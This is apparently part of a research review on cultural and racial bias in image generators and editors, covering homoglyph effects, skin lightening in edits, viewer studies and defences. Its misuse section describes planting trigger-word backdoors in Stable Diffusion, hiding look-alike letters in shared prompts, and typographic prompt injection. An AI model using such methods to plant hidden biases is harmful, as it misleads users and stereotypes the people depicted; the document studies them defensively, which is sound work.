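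### A second map of letters

Ventura and colleagues also mapped how the CLIP encoder from Stable Diffusion 1.4 embeds single characters from the alphabets of their ten languages. Some characters from different languages had the same embedding and formed one cross-lingual cluster. Others formed clusters for a single language. The French and Spanish clusters were close to the English one, while those for Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Greek were closer to the cross-lingual cluster.

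This agrees with the map by Struppek and colleagues in that CLIP separates many characters by language or script. But the shared cluster suggests the separation is incomplete. If two characters from different scripts really had the same embedding, the encoder could not link either one to its own culture.

Ventura and colleagues say that distances on the t-SNE map correlate with how much the generated pictures differ between languages. They give no figure for this correlation, and t-SNE preserves close neighbours much better than distances between clusters. The map is therefore useful for showing which letters group together but is weak evidence that the groups cause the differences in the pictures.

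### The trade-off

Ventura and colleagues call an encoder explicitly multilingual if its training aligns words across languages, as AltDiffusion's does. Such an encoder should respond less to a stray letter. It should also take a weaker cultural cue from a whole prompt in Hindi or Arabic, so the image model would fall back on its default.

AltDiffusion's errors with translated prompts were all American or German, which fits this pattern. But there were only two or five errors across ten languages, depending on which of the paper's accuracy figures applies, and that is too few to establish a general tendency.

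The BLIP-2 scores for national association make the trade-off less clear. Of the six models, the two with explicit encoders have the lowest average (AltDiffusion, 0.25) and the highest (DeepFloyd, 0.53). But DeepFloyd averaged 0.68 on Greek, Arabic, Hebrew, Chinese and Hindi, whose characters are missing from its T5 encoder, and 0.38 on the five languages whose characters T5 has.

DeepFloyd could hardly have recognised Hindi, because its text encoder, T5, lacks Hindi letters. Those scores probably came from English prompts that named the nationality, although the paper labels the whole table as results for translated prompts. The other models' scores may include such prompts too, so the comparison is a poor test of the encoders.

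Results from Shi and colleagues are also evidence against a simple trade-off. AltDiffusion was among the better models at drawing the culture that matched a prompt's language, although it failed to do so in most pictures.

An encoder might also avoid the trade-off by using the whole prompt. It could respond to a full sentence in Greek, which is good evidence that the user reads Greek, and ignore one omicron in an English sentence, which is more likely to be a typing error or a trick. None of these studies tested the same model on both kinds of prompt.

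### Does the effect survive in newer systems?

No published study appears to have repeated the homoglyph test on FLUX, Qwen-Image or GPT-Image. Their encoders give some idea of what to expect, but the last column of this table is inference:

| System | What encodes the prompt | What may happen to a stray Greek letter |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Two CLIP encoders and T5 | CLIP keeps the letter, but T5 probably cannot identify it |
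| FLUX.1 | T5 and one pooled CLIP embedding | The same, with a smaller role for CLIP |
| FLUX.2 Klein and Qwen-Image-2.0 | Qwen language models | The model receives the letter but may treat it as a typing error |
| GPT-Image | A multimodal model, after prompt revision | Revision may replace the letter |

Research on CLIP's sensitivity to single characters continued in 2025, when *Robustness in Both Domains* tested CLIP text encoders on captions with one or two altered characters, such as "#ard" for "yard". The changes used ordinary keyboard characters, so the tests did not measure cultural associations.

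T5 instead replaces characters outside its vocabulary with a single "unknown" token, so it cannot distinguish a Greek letter from an Arabic one. DeepFloyd's T5 encoder has Russian letters but no Greek letters or Chinese characters. In a system that uses only this encoder, a Cyrillic "о" might still suggest Russia, but a Greek omicron should not suggest Greece, though nobody seems to have tested this.

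Results from FLUX.1 suggest that CLIP still matters in systems that pair it with another text encoder. Holtermann and colleagues found that when prompts were in Chinese, the language strongly influenced the model's pictures, whatever nationality the prompt named. If FLUX.1's T5 encoder also lacks Chinese characters, the association with China probably came through the pooled CLIP embedding. But those prompts were entirely in Chinese, and one foreign letter in an English prompt would change the pooled embedding much less. T5 would also still encode the rest of the English text.

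Qwen's language models, like CLIP, use a tokenizer that can break any text into bytes, so a foreign letter reaches the encoder intact. But they have learned from far more text than CLIP, including text in Greek and Russian. They may therefore recognise "οf" as a misspelled "of", or they may treat the letter as a hint about the user's language. Knowing how the tokenizer works is not enough to predict which will happen.

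Prompt revision may remove the homoglyph before the prompt reaches the image model. This is also an inference, and its best support comes from work on exam questions. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) looked for homoglyphs that students could read but language models could not. Popular models recognised many of them and restored the original character, but failed on others, including a look-alike for the digit 7 that people read easily.

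Revision could also make the effect stronger. The language model might treat an omicron as a request for a Greek setting and write "Greek" into the revised prompt, giving the image model an explicit instruction. OpenAI returns the revised text to developers, who could test this by sending the same prompt many times with and without the foreign letter. They would count how often the letter remains in the revised text and look for added references to Greece.

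## What happens to culture when systems edit a picture

A photo uploaded for editing supplies cultural cues even when the prompt doesn't mention culture. Suppose the photo shows a dark-skinned woman in a patterned headwrap at a market stall, and the prompt is "make her a doctor". The editing model probably has to remove the stall, but it should keep her face and skin the same. It could keep or remove the headwrap, since some doctors wear one. The prompt doesn't specify any of this, so the result depends on what the model has learned to keep.

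Editing is easier to study than generation in one respect, because researchers can compare the edited picture with the original. Two studies by overlapping teams have made this comparison, one with scenes from six countries and one with portraits.

### How a picture guides the model

IP-Adapter, an add-on for existing diffusion models, shows one way to combine a picture with a prompt. CLIP's text encoder processes the prompt, and its image encoder processes the picture. As *SwiftPie* (2026) describes, the model then runs cross-attention separately for each input and adds the results:

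layer output = attention to the text + s × attention to the picture

At s = 0 the picture has no effect, and raising s increases its influence. But s applies to everything the encoder extracted from the picture, so adjusting s can't keep the woman's face while removing the stall.

Newer editors that follow written instructions can separate the content of a picture from its appearance. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes two pathways in Qwen-Image-Edit: a language model that accepts images processes the meaning of the scene, and a compressed code carries its shapes and colours. The model still has to learn from examples which parts of a picture a request should change.

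### Six countries and three editing tests

The study of scenes, *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), covers China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States. Its subjects fall into eight categories: architecture, art, events, fashion, food, landscape, people and wildlife. These are divided into 36 subcategories, such as house, dance and staple food. For each country, each subcategory has a traditional prompt ("Traditional house in Kenya, photorealistic"), a modern one, and one that specifies neither, for a total of 648. The team also ran prompts that named no country.

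Five families of downloadable models generated the pictures and then edited them: Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1, HiDream, Qwen-Image and NextStep-1. There were three editing tests:

| Test | Starting picture | Instruction | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated edits | A generated picture | "Change the image to represent traditional house in Kenya", for example, five times in a row | Raters and software |
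| Adding attributes | A green mannequin on a white background | Add a background, text in the local script, food, clothing and traditional accessories, one after another | Raters |
| Restyling | A HiDream picture of one country | "Transform this image into the Korean style", for example | The researchers, by eye |

The 17 raters, two for India and three for each of the other countries, judged only pictures of their own country. In the first test, they saw the original and the first, third and fifth edits side by side in random order. They scored each picture from 1 to 5 for image quality and for cultural representation, and picked the best and the worst. The paper averages the two scores.

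The pictures generated before editing showed the familiar American default. The team grouped each model's pictures by their CLIP embeddings and compared how each country's pictures were spread across the groups. On a scale where 1 means an identical spread, pictures with no named country scored 0.892 against American ones. This was the closest match of any pair, though only slightly closer than China and Korea (0.888). In all five models, both the American pictures and those with no named country tended to look modern. A user who generates "a house" and then edits it toward Kenya is therefore likely to start from a modern American house.

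### What five edits do to a picture

Over five edits, the raters' combined score fell steeply for four of the five models:

| Country | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX.1 | HiDream | Qwen-Image | NextStep-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | −2% | −58% | −63% | −64% | −64% |
| India | +1% | −28% | −24% | −19% | −31% |
| Kenya | −1% | −6% | −13% | −20% | −46% |
| Korea | +2% | −65% | −64% | −61% | −48% |
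| Nigeria | −10% | −63% | −70% | −66% | −69% |
| United States | −8% | −69% | −65% | −62% | −67% |

CLIPScore, which compares the picture with the prompt, rose by 0.7% on average over the same five edits, so a developer who relied on it would have concluded that nothing was wrong.

*Exposing Blindspots* describes the fall in the raters' combined score as a loss of cultural fidelity, but that score also includes image quality. Scores for American pictures fell about as much as those for Nigerian ones, which would be surprising if the models were mainly losing knowledge of less familiar cultures. An automatic score for visual appeal, which does not measure culture, also fell. Its correlation with the raters' scores was 0.78, compared with 0.42 for CLIPScore. Much of the decline is therefore probably a general loss of image quality. Reporting the ratings for culture and image quality separately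 would show how much of the decline was cultural.

Stable Diffusion may have kept its scores because it changed the pictures little. On a measure of visual difference, its pictures changed least over the five edits, and those from FLUX.1 changed most. The differences between countries are also uncertain, because each country had two or three raters. The paper's summary is unreliable here too, since it gives India's average fall as 49.5%, but the five figures in the table average about 20%.

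The team built a culture-aware score to replace CLIPScore. It retrieves Wikipedia text about the subject, a language model turns that text into yes-or-no questions, and a VQA model answers them from the picture. This score fell along with the raters' scores. The paper reports that it matched the raters' choice of best picture 73.8% of the time and worst picture 83.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four pictures. But the detailed figures, for the original as best and the fifth edit as worst, average about 48% and 67%.

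Repeated editing damages a picture because each round starts from the previous result, including its errors. The problem persists in late 2026. *ConserveEdit* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that one request to Qwen-Image-Edit can redraw the whole scene, and that further rounds zoom in and repaint it. A mask, which marks the area the editor may change, helps only partly. When software chose the mask, a face or piece of text next to the masked area still changed in 48% of edits. The study did not examine culture, but the pattern on a headwrap or the lettering on a shop sign could disappear in the same way.

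### Flags, palettes and paintings

In the mannequin test, raters scored image quality, fit with the prompt and cultural fidelity after each addition. Quality fell as the additions accumulated. FLUX.1 produced the best-looking pictures, while Qwen-Image followed the instructions for food and clothing more closely. Text in the local script was often gibberish. Quality scores were lowest after the traditional accessories, but these always came last, so the low scores may reflect the four earlier edits as much as any difficulty with accessories.

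In the restyling test, the two models kept the layout and poses but changed few of the details that distinguish countries, such as clothing, signs and local building styles. Instead, they often added a flag or shifted the colours toward a palette associated with the country. Pictures restyled for countries other than the United States often turned into drawings or paintings, while those restyled as American still looked like photographs.

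The wording of the instruction may explain part of this, because "Chinese style" is a common description of a painting and "American style" is not. A model could reasonably treat the first as a request for art. The researchers report that more detailed prompts made little difference in early trials. They give no counts of flags, palettes or paintings, so the test shows that these shortcuts occur but not how often.

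The researchers also count it as a weakness that people kept their original skin tone and facial features when the target was an African or Asian country. But the test's stated aim was to change the scene while preserving the subject's identity, so a Nigerian woman moved to a Korean street should still look Nigerian. If the user wants an advertisement adapted for Korean customers, however, replacing her with a Korean woman may be the point of the edit.

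Recasting of that kind was very difficult for earlier systems. In *An image speaks a thousand words, but can everyone listen?* (2024), researchers tried to adapt pictures for audiences in other countries. On the easier of two sets of pictures, the best system succeeded with only 5% for some countries, including Nigeria. On the harder set, which came from educational materials and stories, no adaptation for Portugal succeeded.

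### Unrequested changes to people

The expected result is clearer for portraits, because someone who asks to appear as an executive has not asked for a different face. Seo and colleagues took 84 photos from FairFace, a public set of labelled faces, choosing one for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age bands. Each racial group therefore had 12 portraits.

Ten of the 20 prompts described occupations, such as executive, surgeon and cleaner. The other ten involved disability, aging, pregnancy, poverty or similar circumstances. None mentioned race, skin colour or gender. Three downloadable editors (FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit-2511) applied every prompt to every portrait, producing 5,040 edited pictures.

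Depending on the editor, 62–71% of the results showed lighter skin than the original. The table gives the rates for each group, with lightening pooled over the three editors and apparent race change for each editor separately:

| Original portraits | Lighter skin | Race change, FLUX.2 | Race change, Step1X | Race change, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 72–75% | 18.5% | 14.2% | 8.8% |
| Black | 72–75% | 16.7% | 15.1% | 6.7% |
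| Middle Eastern | Not stated | 17.9% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Latino | Not stated | 15.1% | 11.7% | 14.2% |
| Southeast Asian | Not stated | 15.1% | 3.8% | 15.8% |
| East Asian | 54% | 9.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| White | 44% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 1.7% |

On average across the editors, the person's race appeared to change in 14% of edited Indian portraits and 1% of edited White ones. The averages for Latino and Middle Eastern portraits were almost as high as for Indian ones, and the most affected group varied by editor. In one example, an editor made a Black woman look convincingly like an executive but lightened her skin from deep brown to medium tan and changed her hair texture.

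The editing systems sometimes left out the requested change. This happened in 21.6% of Step1X-Edit's results, 6.2% of FLUX.2's and 3.0% of Qwen's. For example, when the prompt for a picture of a Black man described a disability, the picture came back almost unchanged.

### How the study judged lightening

Two AI models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, compared each edited picture with its original. They described the differences, then rated the change in skin tone from 1 (much darker) to 5 (much lighter), with 3 for no change. Any final score above 3 counted as lightening.

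If the two ratings differed by no more than one point, the team averaged them and rounded halves up. This rule favours lightening:

| First rating | Second rating | Average | Final score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 4 | Slightly lighter |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | No change |

One model's vote was therefore enough to record a slight lightening, but recording a slight darkening required votes from both models. This may have made the overall figure of 62–71% too high. The same rule applied to every group, so it is less likely to explain the gap between White portraits and the others.

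The instructions to the two AI judges might explain some of that gap. They included each person's race, gender and age, and a model that associates image editing with the lightening of dark skin could then report lightening more readily. Human ratings provide a partial check. Seo and colleagues recruited 30 raters online, and three people scored each of 500 edited pictures. The raters' average skin-tone scores for the three editors were 3.18–3.22, while the AI models gave the same pictures 3.46–3.64. People therefore saw only about a third as much lightening on average. Their scores still differed significantly between racial groups, which supports the finding that editing affects groups unequally.

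### Lighting or skin?

Neither the models nor the raters measured skin colour directly, and brighter light can make the same skin look lighter. Balestri (2026) notes in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* that lighting, the camera and the background can shift apparent skin tone by more than one step on the Monk scale, a standard set of ten shades. An editor that puts a surgeon under operating lights or an executive in a bright studio could therefore receive a score of 4 without changing the person's complexion. The effect could also be more noticeable on dark skin than on pale skin. Lighting would not explain a narrower nose or different hair, however, so the race-change results are useful supporting evidence.

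An earlier study, *New Job, New Gender?* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024), measured skin brightness instead. Six older models edited 54 photos using 228 prompts that did not mention race, gender or age, and software calculated the average brightness of the skin in each face. On a scale of 256 grey levels, InstructPix2Pix, an early editor, lightened faces by about 24 levels on average for "CEO" and darkened them by about 32 for "taxi driver". The method did not correct for lighting, and an office is usually brighter than the inside of a taxi, so the difference is not clear evidence of a stereotype about status.

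All 20 prompts in the portrait study described a job or a sensitive circumstance, so the study cannot show whether those descriptions caused the lightening or whether the editors lighten skin whenever they redraw a face. With only 12 portraits per group, a few unusual photos could also affect the percentages. A better test of the newer editors would correct for lighting and include a harmless edit, such as a different shirt, as a control.

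The editing systems can preserve appearance better than they do by default. When the team added a written description of the person's skin, hair and features to the prompt, FLUX.2 made fewer unwanted changes, but it also carried out the requested edit less fully. The reported reductions in race-change scores range from 0.06 points for White portraits to 1.48 for Black ones, but these can't be averages over all the pictures. The score initially averaged 1.62 and cannot go below 1, so the average reduction could be at most 0.62. The seven reported reductions average 0.87.

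In a side test on gender, FLUX.2 and Qwen matched occupational gender stereotypes in 84% and 86% of cases, but most of the prompts already contained a "he" or "she" that fit the stereotype, such as "The lawyer hired the assistant because he needed help with cases." An editor that drew a man may have been following the pronoun.

### Can someone use a picture to trigger a stereotype?

These studies show unintended changes under ordinary requests. No published study appears to have tested whether someone could deliberately choose the clothes or setting in a picture to produce a stereotype. The headwrap in the uploaded photo might work like a nationality in a prompt and lead the system to add a dusty street that nobody requested, but this is only a plausible guess. The portrait study can't show whether this happens, because its photos differed in clothing, background and lighting as well as in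 the person shown.

A direct test would keep the person, pose and prompt the same and change only one cue, such as the headwrap. Researchers would then count unrequested changes elsewhere in the picture and ask people from the culture whether those changes were stereotypical.

The closest evidence comes from Robert Wolfe and Aylin Caliskan, whose work Balestri summarises. They found that image generators guided by CLIP could lighten the skin of Black people in a starting picture when the prompt named a national identity. In that work the cue came from the prompt rather than the picture, which only supplied the person.

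Written words inside a reference picture can also influence the result. Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found in *Not Just Text* that identity words such as "African" or "Asian" moved the output of several older models toward those words. Their follow-up, *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* (2025), found similar effects in two commercial systems, GPT-4 and ByteDance's Dreamina, while Midjourney and GPT-4o were resilient. Both studies scored the pictures by their CLIP similarity to the word. Like Relative Bias, this score cannot show whether a picture is stereotypical.

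## Deliberate misuse and effects on viewers

Most of the stereotypes described so far come from training data and design decisions, but someone could also trigger them on purpose. Struppek and colleagues name malicious users, prompt-writing tools and service providers as possible attackers. What each can do depends on which part of the process they control:

| Who acts | What they need to control | What the affected person sees |
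|---|---|---|
| A user who wants stereotyped pictures | Their own prompt | A picture, usually without the prompt behind it |
| The maker of a prompt-writing tool or prompt library | Text that other people paste or send | A normal-looking prompt and a picture that fits it |
| The supplier of an altered model | The training data, the model or its text encoder | Their own unaltered prompt and a picture that fits it |

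### When a homoglyph is useful

A user who wants a stereotyped picture of a Korean actress gains little from a homoglyph. The word "Korean" is a clearer instruction than a Korean letter, which can only suggest a culture, and the user can also ask for particular clothes, poses and surroundings. Safety filters hardly change this, because they are unlikely to block the name of a nationality.

A user might still want to use a homoglyph to make a system look bad. Struppek and colleagues mention a model's reputation as a possible target. Someone could publish a harmless-looking prompt with pictures that all show one ethnic group and present them as the system's normal output. People who retyped the prompt would get different pictures, but they might attribute the difference to chance.

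The distinctive risk is to people who do not know that someone has changed their prompt. Suppose a user copies "A photo of an actress" from a prompt library, and the "o" in "of" is a look-alike Korean character. The prompt looks normal and the picture shows an actress, so the user has no reason to suspect the text. Struppek and colleagues add that people may miss a biased result because of their own biases, for example when a request for "an evil person" produces faces from only one group.

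Even then, a homoglyph helps the attacker only if the user can see the prompt. A tool that sends the final text without showing it could add the word "Korean", or a whole stereotyped description, and get more reliable results. Hidden prompt revision already adds stereotypes this way without bad intent. The attack is also weaker in long prompts, and for pictures of people it is weaker with the letters that are hardest to spot.

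Researchers know about homoglyph attacks on image systems only from experiments. Real cases would be hard to recognise because people often share a picture without its prompt, and retyping the prompt replaces the lookalike character with the ordinary letter.

### Bias planted in the model

An altered model can produce biased pictures even when every letter of the prompt is ordinary. In *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024) altered versions of Stable Diffusion so that a chosen feature appeared when a prompt contained two particular everyday words. For example, a prompt for a president writing a letter produced a bald man in a red tie. The picture still fits the prompt because the prompt doesn't mention hair or ties.

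They report that the planted biases became four to eight times as common, at a cost of $12 to $18. The table shows three cases in Stable Diffusion XL, measured over a variety of prompts:

| Subject of the prompt | Planted feature | Unaltered model | Altered model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A president writing | Bald, with a red tie | 12.0% | 64.6% | 5.4 times |
| A professor in a cinematic style | Female | 8.6% | 68.5% | 8.0 times |
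| A Chinese person eating | Old | 43.9% | 68.8% | 1.6 times |

The only case with a nationality falls well below the reported range. The altered model drew an old person about as often as it drew the other planted features, but the unaltered model already did so in 43.9% of pictures. An attacker can add less to a stereotype that is already strong in the model. The existing stereotype also helps hide the attack, because a user who notices the pattern will probably blame the training data.

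The altered model's pictures matched their prompts almost as well as the unaltered model's, with CLIPScore falling by only 0.1 points in each of the three cases. Naseh and colleagues treat a close match as a sign that users will not notice the bias, but a person could still notice that every president is bald. The bias also sometimes appeared when a prompt contained only one of its two trigger words. In the professor case, the altered model drew female professors for such prompts 48.8% of the time on average, compared with 15.3% for the unaltered model.

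Naseh and colleagues list several parties who could plant such a bias: an employee, the company itself, someone who shares an altered model online, or someone who publishes pictures for a developer to collect as training data. The cost of $12 to $18 does not include getting other people to use the altered model, which is harder.

In *FAMEBIAS*, Roh, Yuan and Mao (2024) tried to make eight public figures appear in pictures of ten jobs, such as chef and judge, by altering prompt embeddings without retraining the model. This requires control of the text encoder or its output, which an employee, a supplier or the system's provider might have. Across 960 pictures from Stable Diffusion 2, a VQA model identified the intended figure in 53% and the requested job in 65%. The two aims often conflicted. When the prompt asked for a doctor and the target was Narendra Modi, the VQA model identified Modi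 in every picture but a doctor in none.

FameBias concerned famous faces, but a cultural version is plausible because Struppek and colleagues changed the apparent culture in pictures by shifting a prompt's embedding in a similar way. An unrequested cultural detail, such as a sari, would be much harder to notice than a famous face.

A homoglyph requires far less access than either method, but it affects only the prompts that contain it, and anyone who checks the character codes can find it. Bias in a model or its encoder can affect every user, and checking the prompts won't reveal it.

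Whether people notice a biased picture also depends on what they expect. In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025), many participants valued diversity but still tended to expect familiar or stereotypical features, and some preferred them. A user who expects every Indian woman to wear a sari may think the generator worked correctly when it produces a planted stereotype.

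### Do stereotyped pictures change viewers' judgments?

A viewer sees the same picture whether someone planted the stereotype or the model produced it by default, so experiments with ordinary AI-generated pictures are relevant to both cases.

For *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed White men. They split 100 participants into two equal groups. In each of 100 rounds, participants saw photographs of a White man and woman, an Asian man and woman, and a Black man and woman, and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. One group then viewed the generated pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, over another 100 rounds, while the control group viewed fractals (abstract patterns) instead. Both groups then repeated the first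 task.

| Group | Chose a White man before | Chose a White man after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw AI-generated managers | 32.4% | 38.2% | +5.8 points |
| Saw fractals | 28.4% | 27.3% | −1.1 points |

The two changes differ by about 7 points, a small to medium effect (d = 0.46, the difference divided by the spread between people). With 50 people per group, the estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1 to 13 points. The researchers report that a follow-up experiment with a slightly different task gave the same result.

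The fractals control for repeating the task, but not for seeing financial managers of any kind. A group that saw a balanced set of managers would have isolated the stereotype better. Participants also knew what the pictures were meant to show, so some may have guessed the purpose of the experiment. The final task came right after the pictures, and Glickman and Sharot say further research must establish how long the effect lasts.

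Another of their experiments suggests that people may not recognise this influence. Participants received advice from different algorithms as they estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right. They thought an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although both had changed their answers by similar amounts.

*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) provides the closest evidence on cultural stereotypes. The researchers showed US residents six pictures of Middle Eastern men, then asked what percentage of Middle Eastern men have beards. Some participants saw ordinary Stable Diffusion XL output, in which every man had a beard. Others saw pictures from a version the researchers had retrained to draw more varied faces. In a similar test, the researchers asked how many Middle Eastern women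 wear head coverings.

In both tests, the stereotyped pictures raised people's estimates above those of a group that saw no pictures, and the varied pictures lowered them. Telling participants that an artist had made the pictures, instead of AI, made no significant difference. Labeling a picture as AI-generated may therefore do little to protect viewers from its stereotypes.

Participants gave their estimates right after describing the facial hair or head covering in each picture, which drew their attention to the feature they were estimating. AlDahoul and colleagues also compared the estimates with those of people who had seen no pictures, not with the real percentages, so a lower estimate is not necessarily more accurate. People can also raise their estimate of how many men have beards without thinking worse of those men.

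### Evidence against a broad effect

A larger set of experiments found no such increase for a less direct stereotype, the association of men with brilliance. In *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025), 1,881 people across three studies used what appeared to be an image generator. The researchers controlled how many women and men appeared in pictures of jobs such as physicist and nurse. Participants then took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words. People get a higher score for this stereotype if they sort faster when they press the same key for words for men and words such as "genius".

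In the first study, people who saw only objects such as books and DVDs scored 0.20 on average. Those who saw stereotyped pictures scored 0.18 or 0.15, depending on how strong the stereotype was, and neither score differed significantly from 0.20. Pictures that reversed the stereotype lowered the score to 0.10. In the second study, people who saw pictures that reversed the stereotype scored lower than people who saw no pictures, but not significantly lower than those who saw objects. In the third study, these pictures had no significant effect.

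These results do not necessarily conflict with the others, because the studies measured different things. Glickman and Sharot, and AlDahoul and colleagues, asked who is a manager or how many men have beards, which the pictures showed directly. The association between men and brilliance is more general and was already strong, so a few dozen pictures may not strengthen it. The studies suggest that brief exposure can change people's estimates of how common a visible feature is, but the evidence that it changes broader attitudes is weak.

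Sim and colleagues also found that people who used image generators more often expressed more gender bias and sexism when asked directly. Repeated exposure may have a cumulative effect, or people who already hold such views may be more likely to use these tools. Researchers would need to follow the same people over time to separate the two explanations.

An experiment in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) suggests that generated pictures can affect decisions about real people. In it, 570 US adults judged job applicants. Participants who had seen very attractive AI-generated faces on some profiles recommended 72.5% of the real candidates for interview, compared with 77.4% among participants who had seen only real faces. The candidates' qualifications were the same in both groups. Pictures the researchers had slightly retouched did not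 have this effect.

The experiment tested attractiveness, not culture. It covered one session and one job, and the researchers chose the AI faces because people rated them highly. In a separate audit of 27 image generators, Alvero and colleagues found that faces requested as Nigerian scored lowest for attractiveness on all three automatic measures. They did not test whether seeing those faces changes how people judge real Nigerians.

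### People who see themselves misrepresented

Stereotyped pictures can also hurt the people they depict, even if they don't change anyone else's opinion. Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024), in *I don’t see myself represented here at all*, studied this with Stable Diffusion 2.1. They first asked 133 online participants to choose 20 of 50 pictures of "a person" and rank them by how well they matched their expectations. The picture participants most often placed in the top two rows ranked only 40th of 50 in similarity to the rest of the set, so what people expected was unusual output for the model.

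The researchers then interviewed 14 users from 12 countries and showed each one pictures generated from prompts that matched their own gender or nationality. A Canadian man of Asian descent found nobody like himself among the pictures of Canadians. An Egyptian woman objected that the model seemed stuck in the time of the pharaohs. A woman from an Indigenous community in Bangladesh accepted that her group was small but was upset that none of the 50 pictures showed it.

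Sexualised pictures drew some of the strongest reactions. For the prompt "woman from Venezuela", the safety filter replaced 8 of the 50 pictures with black squares, and several of the others showed women with little or no clothing. The Venezuelan participant was so angry that she did not speak for the first few minutes of the ranking task.

An Indian man from a city thought it made sense for most pictures of Indians to show rural life, since most of the population is rural. But he objected to the lack of variety and still expected one or two of the 50 pictures to show someone like him.

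The interviews are direct evidence that ordinary output can anger people and make them feel left out, which embedding-based scores cannot show. But they cannot establish how common these reactions are, and Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan say that one or two participants cannot represent a country. Asking people to look for themselves in the pictures may also have made the omissions more noticeable than in everyday use. The researchers warn of possible long-term effects on health, but they recorded reactions during a single conversation of up to an hour.

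## Defences and what each one costs

Before fixing any of these problems, a developer has to decide which behaviour is a fault. Struppek and colleagues developed a way to remove the homoglyph effect, but they also suggest that the effect could be useful. If a model draws Western scenes by default, a user in Seoul can add one Korean letter to an English prompt and get people, buildings and food that look more Korean.

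### Is sensitivity to script a fault?

The case for keeping the effect of single letters is weak. Indonesian and Swahili use the basic Latin alphabet, so their speakers have no special letter to add. A special letter also adds whatever the model associates with its script, and Struppek and colleagues accept that this replaces a Western bias with another culture's bias. Users can instead name the culture they want, for example by writing "Korean" in the prompt.

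The case is stronger for whole prompts, because their language is a better clue to the user's background. Holtermann and colleagues think the right balance depends on the request. They want future systems to adjust to the type of prompt, but they have not built one.

However, users can check only what they see on the screen. If two prompts look identical but produce images of different people, the user can't find the cause or correct it. This objection applies to an omicron hidden in "of", but not to a sentence visibly in Greek.

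### Warnings and character mapping

The simplest defence, which Struppek and colleagues suggest, is to scan each prompt for non-Latin letters before it reaches the text encoder. The system could then block the prompt, warn the user, or replace each look-alike with the Latin letter it resembles.

The Unicode Consortium already publishes methods for this kind of check, including mixed-script detection, which looks for characters from more than one script. UnicodeFYI's *Mixed-Script Detection* explains that a single username or web address seldom has a good reason to mix scripts, so a mixture is a strong sign of fraud. Browsers display such addresses in Punycode, an encoding that exposes the foreign character. This warns people without blocking the site.

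Another method checks whether two texts look alike. UnicodeFYI's *Unicode Security Overview* describes a published table that maps look-alike characters to a common form. Applying the table to a whole text gives its "skeleton", and two texts with the same skeleton look alike. For example, "paypal" with a Cyrillic "а" has the same skeleton as "paypal" in Latin letters.

Sending the skeleton to the image model would damage ordinary English, because the table also covers look-alikes within the Latin script. It turns "m" into "rn", so "a small town" becomes "a srnall town". The documentation for one implementation, on the software directory MetaCPAN, warns that the skeleton is not meant for display, storage or transmission. A developer would need a shorter list that replaces only look-alikes from other scripts.

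The Unicode Consortium designed these checks for identifiers such as usernames, but prompts are usually sentences, in which people often mix scripts. The table shows what two versions of mixed-script detection should do with five prompts. The results follow from the definitions, not from a test of an image system.

| Prompt | Check each word separately | Check the whole prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "A photo οf an actress", with a Greek omicron in "of" | Warns correctly | Warns correctly |
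| "Α city in bright sunshine", with a Greek capital as the first word | Misses the swap, because that word is entirely Greek | Warns correctly |
| "A phọto of an actress", with a dotted ọ | Misses the swap, because ọ is a Latin letter | Misses the swap |
| "A café in Θεσσαλονίκη" (Thessaloniki) | Correctly gives no warning | False alarm |
| "фото еда" ("photo food" in Russian) | Correctly gives no warning | Correctly gives no warning |

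Neither version catches the dotted ọ, which had the strongest effect on pictures of people in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Comparing skeletons would help with the Greek capital, whose skeleton is the English word "A". But the check would also have to consider the surrounding words, because the Russian word "сор" (litter) looks exactly like "cop". Seeing "сор" is suspicious in an English prompt but normal in a Russian one.

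Blocking every non-Latin letter would shut out everyone who writes whole prompts in another script. Struppek and colleagues add that people could no longer write names or places that have no Latin spelling.

Mapping can cause less obvious damage. Applied to the Russian word "еда", it would replace the first and last letters with Latin ones and leave the middle one in Cyrillic, creating the kind of mixed-script word the defence is meant to remove. The result, "eдa", looks nearly the same, but the tokenizer would no longer process it as a Russian word.

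Foreign letters can also be part of what the user wants in the picture. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Thinking Capabilities and Better Text Rendering* (2026) reports that the system improved at drawing text in Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Hindi and Bengali. If someone writes an English prompt for a shop sign and includes the Korean wording, changing those letters would spoil the sign.

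The system would do less harm if it replaced a look-alike only when the surrounding letters or words are Latin, and showed the user the corrected prompt. That would repair "οf" and leave Thessaloniki unchanged, but it would still miss the dotted ọ and any look-alike not on the list.

### Changing the text encoder

Character checks don't change the encoder's cultural associations. Multilingual training might weaken them, although the Korean letter still changed the pictures from AltDiffusion, a multilingual model. Holtermann and colleagues also recommend more multilingual training and suggest using their SoS score to guide it.

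Replacing the encoder in an existing system takes a lot of work. Struppek and colleagues point out that a newly trained encoder will almost certainly produce different embeddings, so the developer would have to retrain or adapt the image model too. Designing the encoder to resist homoglyphs from the start could also make its training less stable and its results worse.

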